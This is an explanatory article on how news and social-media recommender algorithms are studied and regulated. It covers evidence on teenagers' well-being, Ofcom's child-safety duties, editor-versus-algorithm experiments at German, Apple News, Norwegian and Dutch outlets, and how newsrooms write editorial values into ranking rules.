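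Many independent researchers doubt that social media explains much of the distress among teenagers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents in three British and American surveys. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that when studies find a link over time, it is often because young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more or use them differently. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2023 that the research didn't support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

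Campaigners' statistics can be weaker evidence than they seem. CCDH notes that eating disorders became twice as common worldwide between 2000 and 2018, and that there is evidence social media contributes to the problem. But Instagram launched in 2010, so its feed can't have caused any increase in the first ten of those years.

These are strong objections to the claim that feeds have made a whole generation ill. They are less relevant to a girl who sees thousands of posts about self-harm, because most large surveys measured hours of use, not what people saw. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few. Suppose a feed lowers the well-being of 20 in every 1,000 teenagers by ten points on a 100-point scale and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.2 points, which most researchers would call negligible.

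An inquest has the opposite weakness. Walker could examine Molly Russell's life and feed in detail, but he could not observe what would have happened if she had seen different posts. His finding is good evidence about her case, but we can't use it to estimate how many other teenagers are at similar risk.

Showing depressed children more of this material to study its effects would be unethical, but a company could limit repeated posts about self-harm and body image for a random half of its teenage users, then compare the two groups' well-being after some months. Platforms constantly run experiments of this kind to test changes to their ranking. A published trial would do more to settle the dispute than another survey, though it would need very many participants to detect an effect on a small vulnerable group.

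There is a case for showing teenagers fewer body-focused posts even without proof that feeds make healthy teenagers ill. Even if the 223 teenagers were unhappy before they opened Instagram, the software still showed the most body-focused posts to the people most likely to find them painful. Most 13-year-olds would lose very little if they saw fewer of these posts. Those who find support in each other's posts might lose more, and a crude limit that also removed recovery videos could harm them.

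### What British law requires of children's feeds

Britain did create the kind of regulator that Walker had recommended. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting, also oversees online platforms, and the duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's codes set out measures that services can follow to comply. The measures for recommenders depend on the type of content:

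| Type of content | Examples | What the codes ask of children's feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Primary priority | Pornography, and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Leave it out |
| Priority | Bullying, hateful abuse and serious violence | Show it much less prominently |
| Non-designated | Content that promotes hopelessness or shames certain body types | Show it much less prominently |

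Services that carry these risks should also use "highly effective" age checks to find out which users are children. Large services should let children say which kinds of recommendations they don't want to see.

These measures restrict content according to the viewer's age. They also partly limit how much of it children see, since a post that appears lower in the feed reaches fewer of them. But the reduction is the same for a depressed girl as for a classmate who is well. A recovery video that doesn't encourage an eating disorder falls outside the strictest category, which protects helpful material but leaves companies to decide how much of it is too much.

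Ten months after the duties took effect, Ofcom (2026) reported that TikTok and YouTube had "failed to commit to any significant changes" to reduce the harmful content that children see. Both companies maintained that their feeds were already safe for children, but Ofcom said its evidence suggested the feeds were "still not safe enough". Meta agreed to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook, though Ofcom thought it was too early to tell whether the settings would reduce harm.

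Ofcom's evidence came mainly from surveys. In a four-week period, 73 per cent of children aged 11 to 17 encountered harmful content, and 35 per cent of those children, or about a quarter of the whole age group, recalled seeing it while scrolling through a feed. Among children who saw harmful content, 53 per cent recalled seeing some on TikTok and 36 per cent on YouTube. According to Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short*, the share who recalled seeing it in a feed barely changed, from 37 per cent before the duties to 35 per cent afterwards.

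"Harmful content" in these surveys includes bullying, violence and hatred, so the 73 per cent figure does not specifically measure exposure to self-harm or eating-disorder material. The figures also depend on what children remember and are willing to tell an interviewer. Ofcom stressed that the report did not assess whether the companies were complying with the law. It had sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information, and it was considering independent audits and remote inspections that would let it watch the algorithms operate. Such audits and inspections would provide much better evidence than surveys or the companies' assurances.

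In July 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into TikTok's measures to protect children (Tate, 2026, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*). One issue is how TikTok works out who is a child. According to La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026), the company infers users' ages from their behaviour and other data, a method that Ofcom wants platforms to replace unless they can prove that it works very well. TikTok said it was confident that it met its obligations. Age checks affect recommendations because rules for children's feeds can't help a 12-year-old whom the software takes for an adult. Ofcom's research found that 84 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 were using at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13, although some used YouTube through accounts that their parents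 supervised.

By October, Ofcom had reviewed the first nine months of the new duties and found "no significant change" in the proportion of children encountering harmful content, according to Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms*. It also had no evidence that the harm had become less severe. Material about suicide and eating disorders mostly reached children through personalised feeds, and girls saw it most often, as UA.News' *Ofcom finds no fall in children seeing harmful content* reported, citing the Guardian.

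Ofcom also found reductions on some services, including YouTube, Pinterest and Facebook. The improvement on YouTube fits CCDH's result, although Ofcom and CCDH measured different things. The review ended before Ofcom increased its pressure on the companies in spring 2026, so it is an early assessment of the law. Ian Russell called the lack of progress "staggering but sadly not surprising" and wanted Ofcom to investigate the platforms' design. Another 14-year-old, a pupil in Norfolk, had died in May, and Eastern Eye reported a coroner's finding that suicide-related posts she could access on TikTok may have been an important factor.

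*Dijital çağın sosyolojik krizi*, a report in the Turkish tabloid Takvim, says that Ofcom has asked the government to move content about depression and body stigma into the "priority" category. This is the second-highest level of protection, not the highest, as the newspaper claims, so the change would give these subjects a firmer legal status without banning them from children's feeds. Meta, TikTok and X are challenging Ofcom's powers in court.

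The government also plans to ban under-16s from social media, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, from spring 2027. Among under-16s, the safety of feeds would then matter only for those who got past the age checks. Users aged 16 and 17 would still depend on the rules for recommenders.

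## A German news site's experiment with an editor and an algorithm

From December 2017 to May 2018, a large German news site compared its editors with an algorithm by randomly showing visitors either the homepage the editors had arranged or a version in which the algorithm had chosen the fourth story. Facebook, by contrast, had replaced its Trending editors all at once.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), published in *Management Science*, reports that the algorithm's choices could get more clicks on average, but that the editors did relatively better when the software had too little data about a reader. A January 2021 working paper of the same title, by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, describes the experiment at length, and some of its figures make the average result look less clear than the published summary does.

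### One slot on the homepage

The site had more than 20 million visitors a month, was free to read and was funded mainly by advertising. Its homepage listed about 80 articles one below another. Editors selected all of them and arranged them in the same order for every reader. In the algorithmic version, the top three stories stayed where they were. The software filled the fourth slot with one of the remaining articles, and the others moved down. Half of the articles it chose came from at least ten places further down the page.

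The site randomly chose a version again whenever a reader reloaded the homepage or came back after half an hour of inactivity, so regular readers saw both versions many times. This let the researchers compare how the same reader behaved with each version. But they couldn't tell whether the algorithm made people visit the site more often, because almost every regular reader saw both.

The experiment covered 154.6 million sessions, enough to measure even a tiny difference, although the fourth slot attracted only about 3 per cent of the site's clicks, or one click in every 36 sessions.

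### How the algorithm chose a story

The site adapted a method that Google engineers had published in 2010 for Google News. The software sorted articles into narrow categories, sometimes several hundred of them, and estimated how likely each reader was to click on each category. In simplified form, a category's score was

score = T × (N × R + G) / (N + G)

T is the category's share of all readers' clicks over the last few hours or day. N is the number of clicks the site has recorded for this reader. R is the reader's interest in the category relative to everyone else's, so 2 means twice the usual interest. G is a fixed number of imaginary clicks, split among categories in the same proportions as all readers' recent clicks, which keeps one or two real clicks from changing the result much.

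Suppose G is 10, and politics gets 40 per cent of today's clicks and sport 25 per cent. For a newcomer with no past clicks, the fraction equals 1, so politics scores 0.40, sport scores 0.25, and the newcomer gets a political story. For a sports fan with 40 past clicks, twice the usual interest in sport and half the usual interest in politics, politics scores 0.24 and sport 0.45, so the fan gets a sports story. If the government collapses and politics rises to 75 per cent of all clicks while sport falls to 10 per cent, the fan's scores become 0.45 for politics and 0.18 for sport, and the fan gets a political story too.

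The software then picked an article from the category with the highest score. It predicted interest in categories, not individual headlines, and the researchers describe no check on whether the article suited the three stories above it.

### A small loss or a small gain

Readers clicked on the editors' choice in the fourth slot about 277 times per 10,000 sessions. The algorithm's choices got about three fewer clicks, or 1.1 per cent less. But when the researchers compared each reader's algorithmic sessions with the same reader's editorial sessions, the algorithm's choices got about ten more clicks, or roughly 4 per cent more.

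The signs differ because the two calculations include different readers. The raw comparison includes people who visited only once, but the within-reader calculation leaves them out because they have no other session to compare, so it covers about 17 million fewer sessions. The software had no data on these one-time visitors and performed poorly with them.

Rough arithmetic suggests this explanation is about right. The missing sessions alone would turn a gain of ten clicks into a loss of three only if the algorithm lost around 110 clicks per 10,000 of those sessions. The researchers' model gives a loss of about 80 for a reader with no earlier visits. Readers who came two or three times also count for less in the within-reader calculation, which could explain the rest of the difference.

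Claussen and colleagues prefer the within-reader figure, a gain of 4 per cent among readers who return, partly because it reduces any potential bias. But random assignment had already made the raw comparison fair. The raw figure, a slight loss of clicks, is more useful to a manager who wants to know what would happen if the algorithm filled the slot for everybody.

The choice of figure also affects the financial estimate. The researchers assumed that automating the whole homepage would raise all clicks by 3.75 per cent, and calculated that this would bring in an extra $18,270 a month in advertising revenue, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's salary and benefits. With the raw figure, the same calculation would give a loss even before the salary was counted. The estimate also applies a result from one slot to a whole page, where the algorithm would have had to choose the lead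 story as well.

### What the software needed to know about a reader

The editors' choices did better with readers with up to about three earlier visits. The algorithm edged ahead at around five visits, and at 50 its choices got 18.5 per cent more clicks. Further visits added little. In *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors*, written for an MIT research group about the 2019 version of the study, Aeppel put the two level at about ten visits, so the exact threshold depends on the analysis.

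The software identified readers by a cookie, a small file in the browser, so it counted loyal readers as "new" if they deleted their cookies or switched from a phone to a laptop.

The result for new readers is the closest the experiment comes to a like-for-like comparison. An editor had to choose one story for everybody, while the algorithm could choose a different one for each regular reader. With new readers, the algorithm lost that advantage and, like the editor, had to guess what most people would like. The editors guessed better, even though the test counted only clicks.

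Editors may also be harder to beat than a simple popularity list. On Google News in 2007, personalised recommendations got 38 per cent more clicks than a list of recently popular articles, according to the review of earlier tests in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025). The sites and algorithms were different, so the gap between 38 per cent and 4 per cent is only weak evidence of this.

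Readers with typical interests were easier to predict. The researchers measured how typical each person was by comparing their mix of topics before the experiment with other people's. For readers close to the average, the algorithm matched the editors from the start. It did worse with unusual readers, though it learned more from each of their visits. Data from additional visitors to the site improved its early predictions only for typical readers, since most visitors' habits reveal little about someone with unusual interests.

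The published article estimates that the best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13 per cent. The site didn't run this combination, so the figure comes from a calculation, which presumably assigns each reader whichever method had worked better in similar cases.

### The week when the data stopped

On 1 January 2018, a programming error cut the algorithm off from new personal data, and the site didn't notice for six days. The code specified the year as 2017, so the software looked for clicks from January 2017, found none, and kept using what it had learned in December.

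During those days, the algorithm's choices got about 11 per cent fewer clicks than the editors', and its results got worse each day. The loss was smaller for readers with a longer history. The editors' version ran as usual, so the researchers could compare the two under the same news and holidays.

Such a quick decline is surprising, because a reader who likes football will still like it a week later. Much of the algorithm's usual success probably came from tracking the particular stories each reader was interested in at the time. The first week of January is also an unusual week for news, so the algorithm might have performed poorly even without the error. But its results got worse each day, which fits the explanation that its data were increasingly out of date.

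### Days of surprising news

The researchers expected editors to have an advantage during unexpected events, because past clicks contain little information about them. They used Google search data to find days when interest suddenly rose in a political resignation, the negotiations over a new German coalition government and gold medals at the Winter Olympics.

On the gold-medal days, the algorithm fell well behind the editors in clicks on sports stories in the fourth slot. It stayed ahead on political stories, though its lead shrank from 88 clicks per 10,000 sessions to 77 on the coalition days, and from 78 to 29 on the resignation days. These political results are less impressive than the researchers' summary that human judgement "beats the algorithm in specific cases".

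These counts also don't separate what people saw from how much they liked it. If an editor puts a story about a medal in the fourth slot for everyone, clicks on sport in that slot will rise, even if a different story would have got more clicks overall.

A broader test avoids this problem. The researchers counted all clicks on the slot and separated out the days when demand for at least one kind of news was unusually high, which were a fifth of the total. The algorithm got about 4 per cent more clicks than the editors on ordinary days and about 3 per cent fewer on high-demand days. This is decent evidence that the editors did better on high-demand days, though the difference is small. Editors controlled the top three slots in both versions, and the very biggest stories would normally have appeared there, so the test was mostly about the next most important story.

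The editors may have done better partly because the software was old. It updated its scores for each reader only once a day, while an editor could react within minutes. A modern recommender can update much faster and use the text of a new article, so it might reduce the editors' advantage.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023), experienced editors did better than less experienced ones. A site could therefore lose some of the benefit of human judgement by replacing experienced editors with beginners, even if it automated nothing.

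### Whether readers' interests narrowed

The working paper also reports that the algorithm narrowed the range of topics people clicked on. The researchers measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists normally use to show how far a few firms dominate a market. It squares each topic's percentage share of a reader's clicks and adds up the results. Someone who divides their clicks equally between politics and sport scores 5,000, and someone who clicks only on sport scores the maximum of 10,000.

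The index was 6 per cent higher for clicks on the algorithm's choices. An increase of that size from the average of about 7,500 is roughly what would result if a reader with two interests raised the favourite's share of clicks from 85 to 88 per cent. The effect grew with the number of visits, as expected if personalisation caused it, and people whose reading had been narrow before the experiment narrowed it further.

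The researchers describe this as a "rabbit hole", which is a strong term for such a small change in one slot. At the average rate, a reader would click on the fourth slot only once or twice in 50 visits, so for many people the index is based on only a few clicks. The 6 per cent figure applies only to that slot, so it doesn't show that anyone's reading of the whole site narrowed. The abstract of the published article doesn't mention the narrowing.

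The evidence that the algorithm drew in people with extreme politics is even weaker. Aeppel reports that readers in German states with many votes for far-left and far-right parties were more likely to increase their share of political stories when the algorithm chose. But the researchers had voting data only for states, not for individual readers.

### Whether clicks were a fair test

The algorithm ranked articles to maximize clicks on the fourth slot, and the experiment judged the editors by the same measure. Claussen and colleagues sensibly justify this by pointing out that the site depended on advertising, that its editors watched traffic closely, and that the categories with the most homepage space also got the most clicks. They concluded that the editors and the algorithm probably had much the same goal.

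These reasons are good enough for a study of how a site can get more clicks, but they don't make clicks a measure of good editing. Articles get clicks partly because they are on the homepage, so homepage space and clicks would be correlated even if editors never looked at the traffic. The comparison also misses an editor's choice of a sober report on a train crash over one with pictures of the injured, because its categories are so broad that both count as the same kind of news.

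The researchers acknowledge that if editors didn't care about clicks at all, the results would give an upper limit on the value of the algorithm's data. Editors trying only to get clicks would presumably have got more of them, which would have made the algorithm look less useful.

Clicks can be a poor guide even to advertising income. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2021 study of Japan's most popular news app, in which low-quality articles often got many clicks but people were less likely to finish them. When the app recommended only high-quality articles to some users, the advertisements shown among the articles led to more sales.

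One part of a page may also gain clicks by taking them from another. When Google tested the 2010 method on 10,000 Google News users, clicks on the recommended stories were 30 per cent higher than with its previous recommender, but clicks on the homepage as a whole did not rise, apparently because the recommendations had drawn readers from other sections. People did visit 14 per cent more often, which is a better sign that they liked the change. The German experiment couldn't have detected an increase in visits.

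On the German site, clicks elsewhere on the page increased for regular readers and fell for newcomers. For people with no earlier visits, the researchers' model estimates a drop of 660 clicks per 10,000 sessions, more than twice as many as the fourth slot normally received. It is hard to believe that moving a single headline caused so large a drop, and the model may exaggerate the effect at this extreme.

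Editors had already chosen every article the algorithm could pick, so it couldn't promote hoaxes like those on Facebook's Trending list. It could do little worse than make the page slightly less interesting. This was a sensible way to introduce an algorithm, but the results don't show how one would do with everything on the internet to choose from.

The researchers also didn't count unsuitable combinations of stories, such as the swimming feature beside the report of a drowning. There may have been none in five months, but an average number of clicks can't show whether there were.

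### What editors and an algorithm chose for Apple News

In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) compared stories rather than clicks. Apple's news app made this unusually easy because its US version had two prominent lists. Editors picked the five Top Stories, and an algorithm picked the four or six Trending Stories below them.

The researchers first checked whether the algorithm personalised its list. They paid people $4 each to take a screenshot at exactly the same time. Of 83 usable screenshots, 74 contained only headlines that also appeared on a simulated phone with no history. The other nine each had one different headline, left over from the previous update. Changing the simulated phone's location to each of the 50 state capitals made no difference. The algorithm therefore chose one list for the whole country, as the editors did.

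A program then collected both lists for 62 days, from 9 March to 9 May 2019:

| | Top Stories (editors) | Trending Stories (algorithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories collected | 1,268 | 3,144 |
| Different sources | 87 | 83 |
| Share from the most common source | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Share from the three most common | 23.7% | 45.2% |
| Share from the ten most common | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| Evenness (1 = every source equally common) | 0.780 | 0.689 |
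| Average time a story stayed on the list | 7.2 hours | 2.9 hours |

The editors used slightly more sources than the algorithm for far fewer stories, and spread their choices more evenly. They also chose regional newspapers such as the *Miami Herald* when these suited the story, while the algorithm chose no regional sources.

To compare subjects, the researchers looked for phrases that were much more common in one list's headlines than in the other's. Phrases typical of the algorithm's list included "Kate Middleton", "Justin Bieber" and "found dead". The editors' headlines were more likely to mention measles cases, the Affordable Care Act or the Brexit deal, though the film *Avengers: Endgame* was on their list too.

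The algorithm may have worked as intended, even though many people would prefer the editors' list. Apple called the algorithm's section Trending Stories, and royal weddings and celebrity court cases do trend. If Apple had designed the software to find important news from varied sources, it might have produced a different list. Apple gave the editors and the software different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference the audit found between their lists.

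The phrase counts are also crude. Most phrases typical of the editors' list appeared fewer than ten times in two months, and nobody classified each story as serious or light. The researchers measured the variety of sources, but not whether the stories were accurate or whether people read them.

The same data could also be used to criticise the editors. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a new member of Congress, was named in 12 of the algorithm's headlines and in none of the editors'. The editors may have thought that much of the coverage was gossip, or they may have neglected a politician who interested a lot of readers. An earlier study of Apple's British editors, which Bandy and Diakopoulos cite, found that 75 per cent of 1,031 top stories came from six publishers. The American algorithm's list was less concentrated, with about the same share coming from its top ten sources. The British market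 is smaller, but editors clearly don't guarantee variety.

### A recent test at a Norwegian newspaper

Holzleitner and colleagues report a newer experiment at Aftenposten, one of Norway's largest newspapers. For a month, some readers saw articles in the order set by the paper's existing ranking system, which was the same for everyone. For others, a personalised recommender determined 20 per cent of each article's ranking score. Editors kept control over the core of the site in both versions, so the experiment tested adding some personalisation to an editorial product, not replacing an editor.

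Readers of the personalised version clicked more often, scrolled less and spent longer on the articles they opened. The extra reading time makes it less likely that the software merely selected articles with more tempting headlines. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, the paper's publisher, which had an interest in a good result.

They also found that personalisation increased the variety of articles people read and reduced the dominance of the most popular ones, which seems to contradict the German result. The lighter personalisation may have helped, since 80 per cent of each score still came from the common ranking. The two studies also measured variety in different ways. For example, two readers might both open the same political story and the same sports story. After personalisation, one might open two political stories and the other two sports stories. The number of different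 articles read would rise from two to four, while each reader would go from two topics to one.

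## How newsrooms write editorial judgement into recommender rules

Aftenposten's personalised recommender could only reorder articles within limits that journalists and data scientists had agreed. Many newsrooms similarly write down some of their editors' decisions as business rules, which the software applies to every page.

For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, DER SPIEGEL, the Los Angeles Times and Schibsted. Seven of the nine personalise some of what they show. Twelve of the 15 interviewees called business rules a crucial part of building a recommender, and one said their team had written its rules with the editors. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't match a rule to a newsroom. The researchers interviewed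 no editors, so the only accounts of what editors wanted come from the people who built the software.

### Rules in everyday use

The simplest rules concern time. One data scientist said that weather stories have "a very clear expiration" and that editors had some control over it. In a recommender that relies on past clicks, a widely read storm warning can keep a high score after the storm has passed. An expiry time removes the warning even if many people would still open it.

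Lists of the most-read articles usually count clicks over the past 24 hours. An engineer said that, as a result, yesterday's big story often still leads the list at four in the afternoon. For example, a story that got 30,000 clicks yesterday evening would rank above one from noon today that has 20,000 so far. Counting only the past six hours would put today's story first, but would make the list less stable at night, when few people are reading.

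Other rules exclude content that an organisation doesn't want to promote. One organisation removes all political titles from the shows it recommends under headings such as "if you liked this". Someone who enjoyed a flattering programme about a party leader would probably enjoy another, but the organisation doesn't want to promote a political persuasion.

The person who described this rule found such rules hard to manage because another team in the same organisation might have written a very similar rule differently for its own recommender. For example, one team might remove everything in the politics category, while another removes any show whose description mentions a politician. A comedy panel show could then pass the first filter and fail the second, although nobody had decided to include it in only one list. An editor who wanted to change the policy would also have to find out how many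 versions existed.

### The synagogue and Holocaust Memorial Day

A data scientist in the study recalled that the recommender immediately linked a report on arson attacks at a synagogue in New York to an item about Holocaust Memorial Day. Editors told the team that the link might be inappropriate.

The recommender was content-based, so it compared articles rather than readers' habits. Such software often turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for lists that match, much as X matches users to posts. In an invented example with only two numbers, the first stands for Jewish subjects and the second for fires and crime. The arson report has 0.9 and 0.6.

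| Possible link | Jewish subjects | Fires and crime | Match with the arson report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust Memorial Day | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Warehouse fire | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Police protection for synagogues | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.02 |

An article on police protection would be the best link, but the recommender can choose only from what the newsroom has published. If there is no such article, the recommender puts one on Holocaust Memorial Day first. A newspaper that writes about Jewish people mainly when it commemorates the Holocaust will get many such links, so its earlier editorial choices are partly at fault.

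Similar articles tend to make good links. *Content based News Recommendation via Shortest Entity Distance over Knowledge Graphs* (2019) presents ratings of 2,700 pairs of news articles. People judged how similar the two articles were and whether they would have followed a link from one to the other. The correlation between the answers was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. That is strong, but many links between similar articles could still be bad. People can also want to click a link that an editor would find offensive, so even a perfect match wouldn't have settled the synagogue case.

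The data scientist shared the editors' concern and didn't want to "link everything that's related to Jewish people to the Holocaust". The link makes being Jewish the main thing the two stories have in common. Readers may also take it as the newsroom's comment on the fire, perhaps before the police know who started it. A columnist could deliberately connect the two subjects in an essay on antisemitism, but the essay would explain the connection, while a link under a news report would not.

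A rule against such links is hard to word. The narrowest version would forbid links between articles about attacks on synagogues and articles about the Holocaust. An engineer could write that rule in minutes if articles carry tags for both subjects, but it would still allow a Hanukkah recipe to link to a piece about Auschwitz.

A wider rule could block links to Holocaust articles from any article about Jewish people, unless that article is also about the Holocaust. This rule matches the objection more closely, but it could also block links that editors want. If a member of the congregation had survived the Holocaust and gave the newspaper an interview after watching the building burn, many editors would want to link to it from the arson report, and the rule would block the link.

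The objection seems to rest on the principle that a shared religion or ethnicity isn't a good enough reason to link two stories. That principle would also stop the software from recommending a story about Islamist terrorism alongside a report about an attack on a mosque. To apply it, the software would have to work out what else the stories have in common, which subject tags don't record. A language model that read both articles could probably make a decent attempt, though editors would need to check how often it was wrong.

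### Editors who review the links

The same data scientist said the team often holds internal reviews, in which editors look at recommendations with purpose-built visualisation tools. These tools were "very helpful to spot inappropriate pairings". Each bad pairing editors find can lead to a new rule.

How much editors can review depends on the type of recommender. If every reader of an article gets the same related links, a newspaper that publishes 70 articles a day with five links each has 350 links to check, which takes about half an hour at five seconds a link. Personalised pages produce far too many combinations to check, so editors can look at only a sample. News that breaks after a review can also make a previously harmless link painful to readers.

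Three interviewees, including this data scientist, described dashboards that show editors what the recommender is doing. One used such a dashboard to show colleagues that the system wasn't doing what they had asked for. In another newsroom, editors sometimes learned from the data that an article they had expected to do well hadn't attracted the young readers they had in mind.

### Turning freshness into a formula

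An expiry time either removes an article or leaves it in place, but other editorial values are a matter of degree, so a newsroom has to express them as numbers that move articles up or down. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes how the Dutch financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* did this. Its journalists, developers and data scientists agreed that recommendations should be fresh and able to surprise readers, two values that seemed both important and feasible. The researchers then tested only freshness, partly because it seemed a low-risk change.

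Dynamism is the share of articles in an updated list that weren't in the previous version. If two of five articles are new, dynamism is 0.4. The editors' list of five highlighted articles changed about 12 times a day and had an average dynamism of 0.32. At the same moments, the recommender's lists scored 0.16.

To raise that figure, the researchers added a re-ranking step:

freshness = 1 − 1 / (1 + log(1 + h))

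final score = λ × confidence + (1 − λ) × freshness

Here h is the number of hours between the start of the test and the article's publication, and confidence is the recommender's estimate that the reader will click. The weight λ controls how much each part counts, and the researchers set it to 0.5, which had worked best on older data.

Suppose one article came out 24 hours into the test and has a confidence of 0.70, while another came out a day later and has a confidence of 0.68. Without the new step, the older article ranks first. With natural logarithms, their freshness scores are 0.763 and 0.796, so their final scores are about 0.73 and 0.74, and the newer article ranks first.

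The formula counts hours from the start of the test, so the advantage of being a day newer shrinks as the test goes on. By the tenth and last day, that advantage is only about a thirteenth as large, and the older article in the example would stay ahead. A permanent system would need a formula based on each article's current age.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,108 readers to the old or the new ranking in a test that ran from 25 November to 4 December 2019. Dynamism across all the places where recommendations appeared rose from 0.946 to 0.980. The lists also became slightly more varied and less like what each reader had read before.

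Lu and colleagues checked whether increasing dynamism made the recommendations less accurate, using a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the articles a reader clicked on were at the top of the list. The score rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in a box near the top of the front page. It fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in a section of articles that readers might have missed, and from 0.498 to 0.474 on a separate page of recommendations. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that they had increased dynamism "without loss of accuracy". That is a little too confident, since a test with some 550 readers in each group could easily miss a small loss. The participants were also loyal readers who had volunteered, and other experiments were changing the front page at the same time.

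More fundamentally, the formula may not capture what the journalists meant. It gives a routine company announcement from five o'clock a higher freshness score than an exclusive from that morning, which few editors would do.

The researchers had also measured diversity and coverage, the share of the day's articles that readers are shown, but didn't build them into the live ranking. Both require the software to compare many articles or readers at once, which would have made pages load more slowly. A rule about unsuitable links is similarly hard to apply because it depends on two articles. A newsroom could check fixed links before any reader opens the page, but the software would have to check personalised lists each time a reader opens it.

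### A competition with editorial measures

Kruse, Polignano and colleagues (2024), in *RecSys Challenge 2024*, describe a competition in which 145 teams predicted what readers of the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* would click on. The organisers also wanted to know what kind of newspaper each system would produce, so they had the systems choose five articles from the same 250 in 200,000 artificial page views. They calculated four measures from the results:

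- Diversity is the average difference between the articles in one reader's list.
- Serendipity is the average difference between those articles and what the reader has read before.
- Novelty is higher when the articles are less popular with everyone else.
- Coverage is the share of the 250 articles that appears in at least one reader's list.

They compared the teams with simple methods, including one that gave everybody the five most-clicked articles and one that chose at random:

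| | Accuracy | Diversity | Coverage | News | Entertainment | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 89.2 | 0.77 | 63.2% | 41.6% | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Second place | 88.2 | 0.69 | 32.0% | 4.2% | 36.4% | 1.9% |
| Third place | 87.1 | 0.71 | 61.2% | 10.6% | 22.3% | 25.3% |
| Most clicked | 59.7 | 0.84 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Random | 50.0 | 0.75 | 100.0% | 16.0% | 8.4% | 16.8% |

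Accuracy here is the percentage chance that a system ranks an article the reader clicked on above one the reader ignored, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. The best two teams were about one point apart, but one recommended ten times as much news as the other. A publisher who compared only their accuracy would not know how different their recommendations were.

The accuracy figures are also higher than they would be in real use. Some of the data revealed how popular an article would later become, which no newsroom can know in advance. In a follow-up test without this information, the winner's accuracy fell from 88.6 to 77.0.

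The editorial measures have a different weakness, in that they can give high scores to poor models of editing. Random choice scored best for coverage and serendipity, and the list with the highest diversity gave everyone the same five popular articles. Diversity can even give a higher score to a bad combination, since a comic quiz beside a report of a death is more varied than two reports of the death. Kruse and colleagues describe their interpretations as tentative and argue that publishers need to set goals that fit their own editorial values. The measures are useful for that purpose, because an editor who wants at least 30 per cent news can see which systems provide it.

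### From a value to a maintained system

Choosing a measure is only an early part of the work. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a seven-step process, using the example of a news service that wants to show people a wider range of political views. Many of the contributors had worked on large recommenders, and the process is based on their experience rather than on a documented case.

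The team first looks for unintended consequences, because some people reject opposing views more strongly after seeing them. It then develops a measure by asking people whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several perspectives and training a model on their answers. Finally, it compares designs, such as showing other viewpoints under each article instead of changing the ranking.

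After building the chosen version, the team tests it on old data and then on a small group of users. If political variety rises but clicks fall, staff have to negotiate whether the gain is worth the loss. They are most likely to give up an editorial value at this fifth step, because lost clicks are usually much easier to express in money.

The last two steps protect the change after its release. The team limits how far later updates may reduce political variety, so that another team doesn't undo the work by accident. It also keeps checking whether the measure still reflects the original aim. *Het Financieele Dagblad* got as far as the user test. The similar political rules that Kareem and colleagues heard about suggest that, without the later steps, each team may maintain its own version with nobody responsible for the whole policy.

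### Newer results from working newsrooms

Aftenposten is the best recent example of editorial rules in a system that readers use. Holzleitner and colleagues explain that editors place the first four articles by hand, along with three or four others further down. Software fills as much as 90 per cent of the front page, but only from a pool that editors have approved. Rules guarantee a minimum number of certain types of article, such as opinion pieces, and limit how long articles from some sections stay in the pool. Editors can override the placement rules.

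Journalists also give each article a "news value" when they publish it, which the software combines with the article's age to produce a recency score. This solves the problem with the Dutch formula by letting a major exclusive stay above a newer but trivial item. Before the experiment, popularity made up 50 per cent of the score, recency 25 per cent and recent click rate 25 per cent. Adding 20 per cent for personal interest cut these shares to 40, 20 and 20. If a high news value adds 40 points to an article's recency score, it now raises the total by eight points instead of ten. Personalisation therefore slightly reduced the influence of the journalists' judgement, even though nobody had changed a rule.

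In the experiment, which began on 30 November 2023 with about 58,000 subscribers, the personalised version raised clicks per reader by only 1.2 per cent. Its readers clicked on 60.1 per cent of the articles they saw, compared with 52.4 per cent for the others, but this was mostly because they scrolled past fewer articles. These figures exclude the articles that editors had placed by hand.

Aftenposten kept the personalised version, so the rules and the recommender evidently work well enough together. But both groups of readers had the same rules and hand-placed articles, so the experiment can't show how much these contributed. The test also didn't coincide with a major news event, when the editors' control would have mattered most.

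Newer projects try to make the rules easier for editors to write. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) gives a language model written instructions for ranking current affairs stories. The instructions favour stories that analyse the main news of the day and include an expert voice, either a specialist journalist or an outside expert. A byline that names only a news agency, such as Reuters, doesn't count as an expert journalist. Any editor can read and criticise such instructions, unlike a list of weights. The byline test is still a proxy for expertise, since an agency reporter may know more about a subject than a well-known columnist.

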